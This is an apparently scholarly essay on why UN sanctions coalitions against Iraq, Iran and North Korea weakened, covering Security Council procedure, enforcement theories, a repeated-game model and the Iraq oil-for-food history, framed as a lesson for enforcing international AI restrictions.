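# Why Sanctions Coalitions Weaken: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the Prospects for AI

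## What a sanctions coalition does and how its erosion is measured

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, arms sales or travel that one or more states place on another, the target, to change its conduct or limit what its armed forces can do. The states that apply the sanctions and bear their cost are the enforcing states, which the scholarly literature calls senders. A sanctions coalition is a group of states whose joint enforcement gives a campaign its effect. Most campaigns need one because a buyer refused by one supplier goes to another.

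Since 1990 the United Nations Security Council has built three such coalitions over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. All three began with broad support and later weakened. An international agreement to restrict advanced artificial intelligence would need the same kind of joint enforcement, from states that have much to gain by letting it lapse.

### From a resolution to a customs post

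The UN Security Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Article 41 of that chapter covers measures short of armed force. UN News' *UN sanctions* quotes the Charter's list, which runs from cutting economic relations and transport links to breaking off diplomatic ties, and dates the first UN sanctions regime, against Southern Rhodesia, to 1966. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). An abstention does not count as a veto (Galbraith, 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*), so a permanent member can let through sanctions it dislikes without endorsing them. Once adopted, sanctions are mandatory for every UN member, as the sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker explains in an interview with the United Nations.

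A mandatory UN resolution binds governments, and in most countries an exporter risks no penalty until its own government has written the ban into national law. In the United States the president usually does this by executive order; the European Union adopts a regulation that binds firms in all its member states. Because the UN has no customs officers and no court to try smugglers, enforcement then falls to each country's export-licensing offices, port inspectors, bank supervisors and prosecutors.

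Suppose an Iranian firm wants a machine tool that the Council has banned. The maker is in one country, a trading company in a second places the order, a bank in a third clears the payment, and a ship flagged in a fourth loads the crate in a fifth. Any of those five governments could stop the sale, but the buyer chooses the route and needs only one on which no government checks carefully. Strict enforcement in many countries therefore does not make up for lax enforcement in one that has a port and a bank.

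Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, and count almost 3,000 pairs of countries under UN sanctions in 2023. They also find that sanctions affect trade very differently across countries in the same political coalition. Countries with the same legal duty can evidently carry it out in very different ways.

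The Council sets up a committee of all fifteen members to run each sanctions regime. Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions actors and bodies* describes these committees as the main bodies that monitor whether member states comply. They also keep the lists of sanctioned people and companies. Committees decide by consensus, and Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, notes in *Sanctions Committees* (2006) that this gives all fifteen members a veto, whereas only five have one in the Council. Much business goes through a "no objection" procedure, in which the chair circulates a proposal, such as an exemption for a humanitarian shipment, and it passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Dörfler argues in *Security Council Sanctions Governance* that committees can develop different decision habits from the Council's, even though the same states staff both.

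Most committees rely on a panel of experts, a small independent team that gathers evidence of breaches, publishes reports and recommends action, but cannot punish anyone. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) counted 14 UN sanctions regimes, all but three of them with panels, and dates the first panel to 1999. According to Harvard Law School's *SBSCs Primer* (2024), panels exist to give the Council impartial information, and the Council normally sets each panel's mandate, size and duration. Unlike inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who examine the target's uranium, a panel examines what others are selling to the target.

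### Why sanctions outlast their monitors

The Council put no end date on the embargo against Iraq or on its sanctions against North Korea. Ending open-ended sanctions takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto, just as it could have vetoed the original sanctions. This power to keep sanctions in place is called the reverse veto.

Sarah Graham-Brown described the terms for lifting sanctions on Iraq in early 1995 in MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East. Resolution 687, which set the terms after the Gulf War, tied the ban on exports to Iraq to a review every sixty days of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", and the ban on buying Iraqi oil to the narrower conditions of disarmament and a compensation fund. The wording left room for different readings of what Iraq still had to do, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could keep the sanctions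 in place until Iraq had satisfied that member's reading. Boon's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, which deals mainly with civil wars, holds that sanctions are more effective when the criteria for lifting them are clear. The permanent members had criteria for Iraq but did not agree on what they meant.

Galbraith adds that members who foresee this lock-in become wary of voting for sanctions. One remedy is a sunset clause, such as the one-year limit that resolution 1343 of 2001 put on certain sanctions. Another is snapback, the procedure in the 2015 Iran settlement by which UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to prevent it.

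Because of the reverse veto, a government that no longer believes in a set of sanctions usually cannot repeal them. But it can stop trying to enforce them by inspecting fewer ships, asking its banks fewer questions and leaving files unopened. The law stays the same, so anyone who studies a coalition only through its laws will miss this change.

Monitoring, unlike the sanctions themselves, ends unless the Council renews it. The Council appoints panels for limited periods, which, as Security Council Report noted in 2006, need not match the life of the sanctions. A single veto can therefore end a panel. Russia ended the North Korea panel this way in March 2024. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China did the same to the Iran panel, with 11 votes in favour of renewal and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, as AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reported.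 Britain's ambassador said afterwards that the sanctions remained "fully in force", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). She was right on the British reading of the law, but Russia and China had blocked UN monitoring of sanctions they could not repeal.

### The three campaigns

| | Iraq | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening resolutions | 661 (August 1990), four days after the invasion of Kuwait | 1696 (July 2006), a demand to suspend uranium enrichment; 1737 (December 2006), the first sanctions | 1718 (October 2006), after the first nuclear test |
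| Peak UN measures | Near-total ban on trade, in place from the start | 1929 (June 2010): ban on major arms sales and ballistic missile work, cargo inspections, limits on banks | 2375 and 2397 (September and December 2017): bans on textile exports and on most other main exports, a cap on fuel imports, expulsion of workers abroad |
| Status in October 2026 | Over: resolution 1483 lifted all but the arms embargo in May 2003, after the US-led invasion | Lifted under the 2015 deal, restored on 27 September 2025; Russia and China deny that they are in force | In force, without a UN panel |

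The purpose of the Iraq embargo changed while it was in force. The Council imposed it to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. After war achieved that in early 1991, resolution 687 in April kept the embargo in place as a disarmament measure, and also required Iraq to accept Kuwait's borders and return property and missing people. States that had joined to reverse an invasion were now enforcing something closer to a peace treaty. Embargoes this broad have since become rare. By Felbermayr and colleagues' figures, complete trade bans affected 3 percent of all country pairs in the early 1990s and less than a tenth of a percent since 2003. The campaigns against Iran and North Korea began with narrow lists of goods and people and grew by stages.

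Governments now disagree about the law on Iran sanctions as well as their enforcement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany hold that snapback restored the old UN sanctions. Russia and China hold that the three European governments had no right to use snapback, and that all remaining UN restrictions expired on 18 October 2025 along with resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal.

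### Four ways to see erosion

Erosion is a lasting fall in enforcement while the sanctions remain legally in force. It is usually called sanctions fatigue when the length and accumulated cost of a campaign cause it; a change of alliances can cause the same fall much faster. Nobody measures enforcement directly, but there are four indirect signs of it, and they can conflict.

Council votes are public, dated and easy to count, but on their own they are a poor guide to whether a coalition is eroding. On 26 September 2025 a draft that would have prolonged Iran's relief from sanctions failed with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A year later the vote on the panel was 11 to 2. The two drafts dealt with different questions, but the number of members on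 the sanctions side rose from nine to eleven while their opponents fell from four to two. Over that same year the Iran committee did not meet once, as Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reported. Part of the shift in votes is due to rotation, since five of the ten elected seats change hands every January. Votes also don't show when a government supports sanctions in New York but lets its traders keep doing business with the target. And because of the reverse veto, members have little reason to propose a repeal that they know will fail, so some of the opposition never reaches a vote.

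A second sign is whether the monitors work, meaning that the committee has a chair and meets, and that the panel has members and publishes reports. Iran's monitors fail on every count. More than nine months into 2026, Council members had not agreed on who should chair the committee, and diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel in April. This evidence is harder to fake than a vote, but it reveals little about what individual governments do, since American or European customs officers can inspect cargo without a UN panel. Breach counts also mislead, because a long report may mean that enforcement is collapsing, or only that the investigators are good and states are answering their letters. The state of the monitors is barely usable as a measure for most of the Iraq campaign, because panels did not exist before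 1999. A monitor outside the UN would make the measure even harder to interpret. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that on 1 October 2026 the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, promised to pursue an independent multilateral monitor for Iran. Such a body could publish reports, but states that reject the sanctions would have no duty to help it.

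Trade with the target is the measure closest to what sanctions are for. If a neighbour's sales of a banned good climb back to their old level, enforcement there has failed, however its diplomats vote. But the most important trade is the trade that somebody has reason to hide. Russia stopped publishing its official trade data in April 2022, a gap that the North Korea panel noted in its last report, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026). Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, cites a US Treasury estimate of about $14.7 billion in financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026 with possible links to Iranian shadow banking, the exchange houses and front companies that settle payments for sanctioned Iranian clients. Customs data would not show most of that activity. Trade data can also make enforcement look stricter than it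 is. North Korea's recorded trade collapsed after it shut its borders against the coronavirus in 2020, although no government had tightened enforcement.

National prosecutions, fines and cargo seizures show whether a state will put effort and political capital into punishing its own firms. They are the best test of will among the four measures, but they have the worst data. Cases surface years after the shipment, many end in quiet settlements, and some governments publish nothing. A lack of prosecutions may mean that exporters are complying or that prosecutors are not pursuing violations. Comparisons therefore work best within one country over time. If a government used to bring several cases a year and stops while trade with the target grows, it has very probably changed its policy, even if it hasn't said so. American blacklistings of foreign firms should be counted separately because they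 are administrative acts, often secondary sanctions (penalties on foreigners for dealing with the target). A burst of them may mean that other governments have stopped policing those firms themselves.

### Enforcement is one question, results another

None of the four signs shows whether the target gave in. Most research on whether sanctions "work" is about that question, and the results are discouraging. Security Council Report cites a study by Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert which found that UN sanctions succeeded in coercing their target 10 percent of the time, in constraining it 27 percent of the time, and in sending a signal 27 percent of the time.

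An older and widely used measure comes from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, whose method Jentleson (2000) critiques in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the enforcing state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A case that scores 3 on both scales therefore succeeds, while a case in which the state fully achieved its goal but the sanctions' contribution scored 2 has a product of 8 and fails. They found a success rate of 34 percent by this rule, which does not take into account whether the coalition held together.

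A coalition's unity and its policy's success do not always go together. The Council adopted its North Korea sanctions unanimously from 2006 to 2017, and over those years North Korea carried out six nuclear tests. Measured by votes, the coalition was intact while the policy was failing. The Iraq embargo was widely evaded by the late 1990s, yet the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of the weapons the embargo was meant to remove. How much of that was due to sanctions, and how much to inspectors and bombing, is still disputed. The first phase of the embargo also left open whether sanctions could have forced Iraq out of Kuwait, because the war began after five months. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that economists tended to expect the embargo's cost to drive Iraq out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it.

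The most important error here is what Jentleson calls a false negative, a case that scholars count as a failure of sanctions although the fault lay elsewhere. In some of these cases, the sanctions worked but the rest of the strategy failed. In others, the sanctions failed but could have worked if governments had designed and applied them better. A campaign that lost its enforcers halfway may belong in the second group, but showing this requires evidence that enforcement fell before the policy failed and that the target would have yielded to more pressure. Dated votes, trade figures and court records can help establish the timing, but no measure of erosion can show how the target would have responded to more pressure.

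## Why governments stop enforcing sanctions

A government that enforces sanctions loses trade every year, but the resulting security benefits every country the target might threaten, including those that keep trading with it. Each government would therefore prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Economists call this free-riding, and most theories of why sanctions coalitions weaken start from it. The theories differ over what stops governments from free-riding, and much of their evidence concerns how coalitions form, which is easier to observe than how they weaken.

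### Getting others to join

Sanctions usually have a leader, the state that proposes them and recruits others. Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, studied how leaders recruit, using 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed histories, including the American-led embargo over a Soviet gas pipeline and Britain's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War. A leader can offer a reluctant government something in return for joining, or threaten it over an unrelated matter, but neither works unless that government believes the leader will follow through. Martin argues that leaders make themselves believable by putting their own reputations at risk. A leader that has accepted heavy losses from its own sanctions, or has taken the case to an international institution, will look unreliable if it backs out. Political scientists call this damage to its reputation an audience cost.

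American credibility was weak in the pipeline dispute. In 1982 American firms lobbied Congress to soften the sanctions, and members introduced bills to end them. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, infers that Congress would not have supported escalation to a trade war.

Across the 99 cases, cooperation was highest where the sanctions were costly. Martin also modelled how many countries would cooperate under various conditions. In every scenario the 95 percent confidence interval reached down to one country, so the model indicates the direction of the effects but hardly their size. She also points out a selection problem. If every government waits for another to take the lead, no sanctions follow and the case never enters the data. This may partly explain why the sanctions we observe have leaders.

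These results concern the start of a sanctions campaign. They don't show whether a partner that joined because it believed the coalition's leader will still be inspecting cargo eight years later.

### Drezner's case that enforcement is the weak point

By 2000, at least four statistical studies had found that successful sanctions were the ones with the least cooperation, even though a larger coalition does more damage. *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 1999) also noted that multilateral sanctions often achieve less politically despite their greater economic force. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) examined whether additional members make sanctions less effective through bargaining or enforcement. Bargaining could be the problem if coalitions form mainly over issues on which nobody will yield, or if members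 can agree only on a rigid demand that leaves no room for compromise. Enforcement could be the problem if members drop out and the target, expecting this, waits.

He used the Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott cases from 1914 to 1990, but excluded cases settled by armed force from some tests. In 61 of 110 episodes, the leading state had no help. Only ten episodes reached the highest of four levels of cooperation, and in those the enforcing states together accounted for an average of 56 percent of the target's trade. An international organisation supported the sanctions in 24 episodes.

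The bargaining explanations fit the data poorly. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between established enemies, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer. The enforcement explanation fit better. More cooperation was associated with smaller concessions from the target when sanctions lacked an organisation's support (significant at the 1 percent level), and with larger concessions when they had it. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level for the size of concessions and just missed that level (p = 0.065) on a simpler measure of success.

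Enforcement can fail because firms smuggle or because governments change policy. Trade by states that never joined, the subject of Bryan Early's theory of sanctions busting, is a separate problem. Without an organisation behind the sanctions, the target's losses rose from about 1 percent of national product when one state acted alone to 3.3 percent at the highest level of cooperation, close to the 3.7 percent imposed by similar coalitions with an organisation. If smuggling were the main problem, losses should not have grown as more states joined. Drezner concluded that the main problem was governments retreating from the sanctions, which he called backsliding.

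His main example is the American grain embargo that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged not to exploit it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew from the pledge, and in April 1980 it signed a deal guaranteeing five years of exports. Australia and then Canada began selling more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

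Drezner argues that an international organisation can help sustain sanctions even if it never punishes members that break them. It can direct compensation to wavering members and reassure each government that the others are still enforcing the sanctions. It also gives ministers a justification to offer exporters at home. Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea in 1993–94 without UN backing, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. A UN mandate would have made the domestic dispute over sanctions easier to face.

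Drezner's measure of cooperation records only what states committed to at the outset, so he inferred the decay of coalitions in his data from the small concessions that followed. But a coalition that held together perfectly while making an impossible demand would look the same in his regression, and his proxies for hard demands, such as territorial disputes, are rough.

His coefficients also give much stronger evidence that coalitions without an organisation do badly than that coalitions with one do better than a state acting alone. In his model of the size of concessions, with the target's losses held equal, a coalition at the highest level of cooperation but without an organisation scores about 1.8 points below a lone state on the model's internal scale. With an organisation, the same coalition scores only about 0.5 points above the lone state. Its real advantage is probably larger, because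 larger coalitions hurt the target more and this comparison leaves out that effect.

The campaigns against Iraq, Iran and North Korea are hard to reconcile with the theory, because all three weakened despite UN backing. Drezner was mainly concerned with governments that openly lift their sanctions, as Argentina did. A UN mandate discourages this, but it does much less to stop governments from quietly neglecting enforcement.

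### Newer data, and the coalitions nobody built

In 2009 Bapat and Morgan, in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, repeated the comparison on a newer and much larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). Across its 888 cases, multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. If that is right, much of the puzzle Drezner was explaining came from the older data. Of the three explanations they tested, the one that held up was that partners help when there is a single demand, but when there are several, a coalition does better than a lone state only if an institution holds it together. Walentek, in *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, cautions that the data contain few multilateral sanctions with several demands, so a handful of miscoded cases could have produced the finding about them.

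The link between international institutions and successful sanctions does hold when the data change. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, by Kobayashi, Heinrich and colleagues, varied the statistical model and found that only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target predicted success at every stage of a dispute. But the Security Council adopts sanctions when its permanent members already agree, so their agreement may explain the success that these studies credit to the institution.

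Coalitions are also hard to judge by their results, because governments tend to build them for hard cases. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two episodes from the early 1990s. The embargo on Iraq, which had record international cooperation, cost the country about half its pre-war national product but did not get it out of Kuwait. The United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over housing construction in the occupied territories, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements in 1992. Drezner argues that a target concedes less to an adversary because it expects the adversary to use any concession against it in the next dispute. On this view, Iraq's refusal had more to do with the demand, or with Iraq's relationship to the countries making it, than with any weakness in the coalition.

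Wei (2023), in *Strategic Third-Party Actors in Economic Sanctions*, also found that leaders are less willing to form a coalition the further apart its members' foreign-policy preferences would be. Most coalitions in the data therefore join states that already agree on a good deal, but even these states bargain over costs. When the United States and its allies sanctioned Russia in 2022, they initially exempted Russian diamonds bound for Belgium, uranium for France and Italian luxury goods. UN sanctions need at least the acquiescence of Russia and China, whose preferences are often far from Washington's, so the general statistics probably make UN coalitions look more durable than they are.

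Walentek tested whether repeated dealings and a good reputation help the country leading a sanctions campaign find partners. He studied 145 TIES cases in which the lead country had threatened sanctions through an international organisation, 102 of them multilateral. Each additional year the lead country had belonged to the organisation was associated with about 5 percent higher odds of a multilateral campaign. The odds were roughly four times as high for lead countries with a strong record of commitment in their last five sanctions episodes as for those with a weak record. Extra years of membership made almost no difference for countries with a strong record, which suggests that long acquaintance can substitute for a good reputation.

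These numbers deserve some caution because years of membership increase over time, so they may reflect a general trend towards joint sanctions. Walentek also had to impute some missing values for past commitment. Like Martin, he explains who joins sanctions.

### How long sanctions last

Duration studies, such as Bolks and Al-Sowayel (2000), measure how long sanctions stay in force. They use the hazard rate, which is the chance that sanctions still in force at the start of a year will end during it. If 100 sanctions campaigns begin and 30 end in the first year, the hazard rate for that year is 30 percent. If 7 of the remaining 70 end in the second year, the rate falls to 10 percent. If sanctions fatigue led governments to repeal sanctions, the rate should rise as campaigns age.

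Drezner's figures do not show sanctions becoming more likely to end as they age. The most common length in his data was under a year, the average was about five years, and 70 percent of episodes lasted less than five. He fitted a Weibull model, which allows the rate at which episodes end to rise or fall over time. Its shape parameter was 1.015, where 1 means a constant rate, so other things equal, sanctions in their tenth year were about as likely to end as sanctions in their second. Neither cooperation nor institutional support had a detectable effect on length, but each step on a three-point scale of prior relations, from hostile to friendly, shortened an episode by about 40 percent. But the model treats all endings alike, whether the target gave in or the enforcing states gave up. If targets become less likely to yield over the years while enforcing governments grow more tired, the two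 trends could cancel out and leave the overall rate constant.

A change of leader can also end sanctions. Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam found this mainly in countries that were not democracies.

Other scholars have the opposite worry, that sanctions continue after they have stopped serving a purpose. In *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, Vlasova argues that governments rarely lift sanctions. The losses they have already accepted make it harder to admit failure, and leaders who give up risk looking weak to voters and future targets. The enforcing states also have to act together, which their differing interests often prevent. Over a long campaign, the goals may shift until the original ones can no longer be achieved.

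Her main statistic is a widening gap between the number of sanctions in force and the number newly imposed each year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because long campaigns pile up. If ten campaigns began every year, nine lasting one year and one lasting twenty, then after two decades 29 would be in force at any time. Twenty of those would be the long kind, even though nine in ten campaigns end within a year. Campaigns can therefore be short on average even when many of the sanctions in force are old.

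The difficulty of ending sanctions is consistent with theories of backsliding, because governments can stop enforcing sanctions without repealing them. A minister who repeals failed sanctions has to defend a public reversal, which is usually unnecessary if the minister moves inspectors to other work instead. Duration studies will count sanctions neglected in this way as still in force.

Some governments may never have cared much about enforcement. Walentek discusses the theory that leaders impose sanctions to please voters at home. If so, leaders would win approval when they announced sanctions, and enforcing them afterwards would bring mostly drawbacks. His tests favoured the view that states cooperate to make sanctions work, but they concern why coalitions form. A leader could want results at the start and settle for appearances later.

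### Staying or leaving as a repeated game

In a simple model, an enforcing state gains security worth s each year and gives up trade worth c, for a net gain of s − c. If it quits while the others continue, it gets s for one more year without giving up c. The coalition then collapses, leaving the state with ordinary trade but no security, an outcome valued at zero.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Enforcing indefinitely is worth

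(s − c) + δ(s − c) + δ²(s − c) + … = (s − c)/(1 − δ).

Quitting is worth s. Enforcement therefore pays as long as (s − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ s. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives s − c ≥ s − δs, or

c ≤ δs.

A government will keep enforcing sanctions only if the trade it gives up this year is worth no more to it than the security it expects next year, discounted for the wait. Walentek derives the same condition as w ≥ c/b, where w is the probability that two states will deal with each other again, c is the cost of cooperation and b is its benefit.

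If a government suffers a penalty p every year from the year it quits, perhaps in lost business or standing, quitting is worth s − p/(1 − δ) and the condition becomes c ≤ δs + p. The penalty has to recur to have much effect, because a single fine of P raises the highest c the government will accept by only (1 − δ)P, or a tenth of P when δ is 0.9.

Take s = 10, δ = 0.9 and c = 4 in year 0. The state will bear costs of up to 9, so enforcement looks safe. But let the forgone trade grow by 15 percent a year, as it might in a booming technology such as AI. The cost reaches 8.05 in year 5 and 9.25 in year 6, when the condition fails. Other assumptions move the date:

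| Situation | Condition | Highest cost the state will bear | First year it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | c ≤ δs | 9 | 6 |
| Recurring penalty of 2 on defectors | c ≤ δs + p | 11 | 8 |
| Partners take three years to notice a defection | c ≤ δ³s | 7.29 | 5 |
| One-in-five chance each year that the coalition breaks up anyway | c ≤ 0.8δs | 7.2 | 5 |
| The state values the security at 5 instead of 10 | c ≤ δs | 4.5 | 1 |

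Slow detection lets a defector trade for longer before it loses the security. In the game, this represents the loss of a panel of experts. Sanctions fatigue corresponds to a rise in c, and a change of alliances to a fall in s. A fall in s can end enforcement even if trade losses have not grown.

The table assumes that governments expect this year's cost to persist. A government that foresees the cost rising knows it will want to leave in year 6, but this alone does not make it leave earlier. In year 5, enforcing once more and leaving the next year is worth 10 − 8.05 + 0.9 × 10, or 10.95, against 10 for leaving immediately. But this assumes the others are still enforcing in year 6, and they may face the same rising costs. If every government expects all of them to quit in year 6, enforcing in year 5 brings no future security, so none of them enforces in year 5. Then there is no reason to enforce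 in year 4 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

Real governments don't know how much cost the others will bear, which keeps the unravelling from being complete. It can still begin well before any government finds its costs unbearable. Argentina's grain sales in 1980 may have had partly this effect. They gave Canada and Australia reason to doubt that restraint would achieve anything, even though they didn't make restraint more expensive for either country.

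## How France, Russia and China turned against the Iraq embargo

France, Russia and China all voted for the embargo on Iraq in August 1990 and for the disarmament terms of April 1991. In December 1999 none of them would vote for the resolution to bring weapons inspectors back, and in June 2001 Russia promised to block a reform that the United States and Britain had designed to save the sanctions. Iraq offered all three countries a lot of money, but mostly after they had begun to dissent. American and British diplomats nevertheless tended to blame money for the dissent.

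### Debts, oil fields and the first split

Russia had a financial reason to want the embargo lifted. In August 2000 its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan that trade with Iraq had been worth about $2 billion a year in the late 1980s, that Iraq owed Russia more than $7.8 billion, and that Russia had lost more than $22.7 billion because of the sanctions. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), the final report of the UN's Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, cites the letter. The loss figure looks high, since ten years of trade at the old level would have come to $20 billion, and only part of that was profit. But Iraq had little prospect of repaying the debt while it couldn't sell its oil freely. By early 1995, Sarah Graham-Brown reported in MERIP, France and Russia were also discussing terms for exploring new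 oil fields in southern Iraq.

The disagreement became public after late 1993, when Iraq dropped talks on limited oil sales, demanded a complete end to sanctions, and accepted the permanent monitoring of its weapons sites that it had resisted for two years. Russia and France wanted the Council at least to issue a statement taking note of this, but the United States and Britain blocked it, according to Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American scholars of sanctions. Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN inspectors (UNSCOM), had encouraged Iraq to expect some relief in return for accepting monitoring. He now had to say that relief would come all at once or not at all.

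In March 1994 the Security Council ended a regular sanctions review without an agreed statement for the first time, the political scientist Marc Lynch wrote in MERIP in 2000. France, Russia and China argued that Iraq was close to meeting the disarmament conditions for selling its oil again. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq to comply first with every relevant resolution, including resolution 688 on the treatment of its own population. France replied that 688 was not a binding Chapter VII decision, so the Council could hardly make compliance with it a condition.

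Iraq then gave both sides new evidence. In October 1994 it moved troops towards Kuwait, which confirmed American and British distrust. In November, after Russian mediation, it recognised Kuwait's border. France resumed low-level diplomatic relations with Baghdad in January 1995. That summer Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected and revealed how systematically Iraq had deceived the inspectors. According to Lynch, the revelations slowed the split only for a while.

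### Inspections and the bombing of December 1998

The United States bombed southern Iraq in September 1996, after Iraqi forces moved into Kurdish areas. Russia and France condemned the bombing, and even Kuwait declined to support it. In 1997 American officials began to say publicly that sanctions would stay until Iraq had a different government, a condition that was not in Resolution 687. The change also undermined the inspectors, because Ekeus had relied on the prospect of an end to sanctions to get Iraq to cooperate.

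In June 1997 all fifteen members of the Security Council condemned Iraq for obstructing inspections. In October, five members, including France, Russia, China and Egypt, abstained on a similar resolution. Between the two votes, Richard Butler replaced Ekeus, and his inspectors made more surprise visits to sensitive sites. His critics accused him of serving American interests by never certifying that Iraq had disarmed. Butler answered that Iraqi concealment left him little choice.

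The coalition could still act together when Iraq's breach was plain. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998, and the Council condemned it unanimously in September. Iraq backed down in November when faced with another unanimous resolution. French and Russian officials could not understand why Iraq had provoked this confrontation just as the Council was moving towards their position. Lynch suggests that the members' interests would have split the coalition anyway, and that Iraq's conduct may at times have delayed the split.

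A month later Butler withdrew his inspectors without consulting the Council. The United States and Britain then began bombing Iraq, in an operation called Desert Fox, while the Council was in session. The inspectors stayed away for almost four years.

### The rival drafts of 1999

In January 1999, France and Russia each presented a plan to end the oil embargo but keep some form of weapons monitoring, according to press reports collected in Global Policy Forum's *UN Security Council*. Canada proposed a review of disarmament and humanitarian conditions, which led to expert panels. By June two drafts were competing, and Clawson (1999), in *Why a New Security Council Resolution about Iraq?*, compared what would happen under each if the permanent members later disagreed. The Russian and French draft would have phased out sanctions automatically unless the Council adopted a new resolution to stop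 this, which Russia, China or France could have vetoed. The British and Dutch draft would have suspended sanctions for 120 days at a time, so the United States could have vetoed each renewal of the suspension.

The choice between the drafts would therefore mainly determine who held the veto once relief had begun. Under the first draft, one friendly permanent member could have protected Iraq's relief even if Iraq cheated, while under the second the United States could have ended the relief even if Iraq complied. Distrust of Washington was a good reason to prefer the first draft, and distrust of Baghdad was an equally good reason to prefer the second.

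The United States accepted the British and Dutch approach in June. In November the Council extended the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods, by two weeks instead of the usual six months, to force an agreement. The next extension was for one week, and France refused to vote for it.

Resolution 1284 passed on 17 December 1999, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. It created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales. Its terms for sanctions relief, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry describes them, followed the British design. If Iraq cooperated for 120 days once monitoring was fully working, the Council intended to suspend sanctions for a renewable period of 120 days. Russia's UN ambassador, Sergei Lavrov, blamed the year of deadlock on the December 1998 bombing. He welcomed several provisions and the removal of a demand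 for "full co-operation", a phrase he called "extremely dangerous". The adopted text asked instead for cooperation "in all respects", which is about as open to dispute.

France, Russia and China had not committed to pressing Iraq to accept the plan. Iraq refused to let the inspectors in until September 2002, when an American invasion was a real possibility.

### How Iraq used its buying and selling

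Iraq had sold almost no oil legally for six years when oil-for-food exports began in December 1996. The money went into a UN-controlled account, and the UN had to approve both the oil price and Iraq's purchases. But Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers. Over the life of the programme, it sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614.

At first Iraq would sell oil to almost anyone who could send a tanker, and its first buyer was an American, Oscar Wyatt. In the second half of 1997 it started choosing buyers for political reasons. Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan told Volcker's investigators that Iraq had sold to American companies early on in the hope of softening American policy, saw no change, and gave their share to Russian companies instead. From mid-1998 Iraq refused to sell directly to American, British and Japanese companies, and a committee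 led by Ramadan divided up the oil. Russia's energy ministry usually sent Baghdad a list of the Russian companies that should receive it. Russian companies contracted for $19.3 billion of oil, about 30 percent of the total, and French companies came second. American companies still got a good deal of the Russian share by buying it from Russian intermediaries.

Iraq sold some of this oil through vouchers, which gave the holder the right to buy a set number of barrels. The holder did not need a tanker or any knowledge of oil, because a trading company would take over the purchase and pay the holder a premium of 10 to 35 cents a barrel. Iraq gave vouchers to oil companies, but also to politicians, parties and people who campaigned against sanctions. Iraqi oil ministry records include allocations in the names of Russia's Communist Party and Liberal Democratic Party. A former Iraqi official told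 the Independent Inquiry Committee that recipients did not have to do anything specific in return, and that speaking up for Iraq was often enough.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, broke down Iraq's oil vouchers by the recipients' nationality in *Regime Finance and Procurement*, the finance chapter of its report. By volume of oil, 30 percent went to Russian recipients, 15 percent to French and 10 percent to Chinese. Iraq allocated 4.4 billion barrels in all, but buyers collected only 3.4 billion. The group warned that a name in an Iraqi file shows whom Iraq courted, but not necessarily that the person accepted or that the sale took place.

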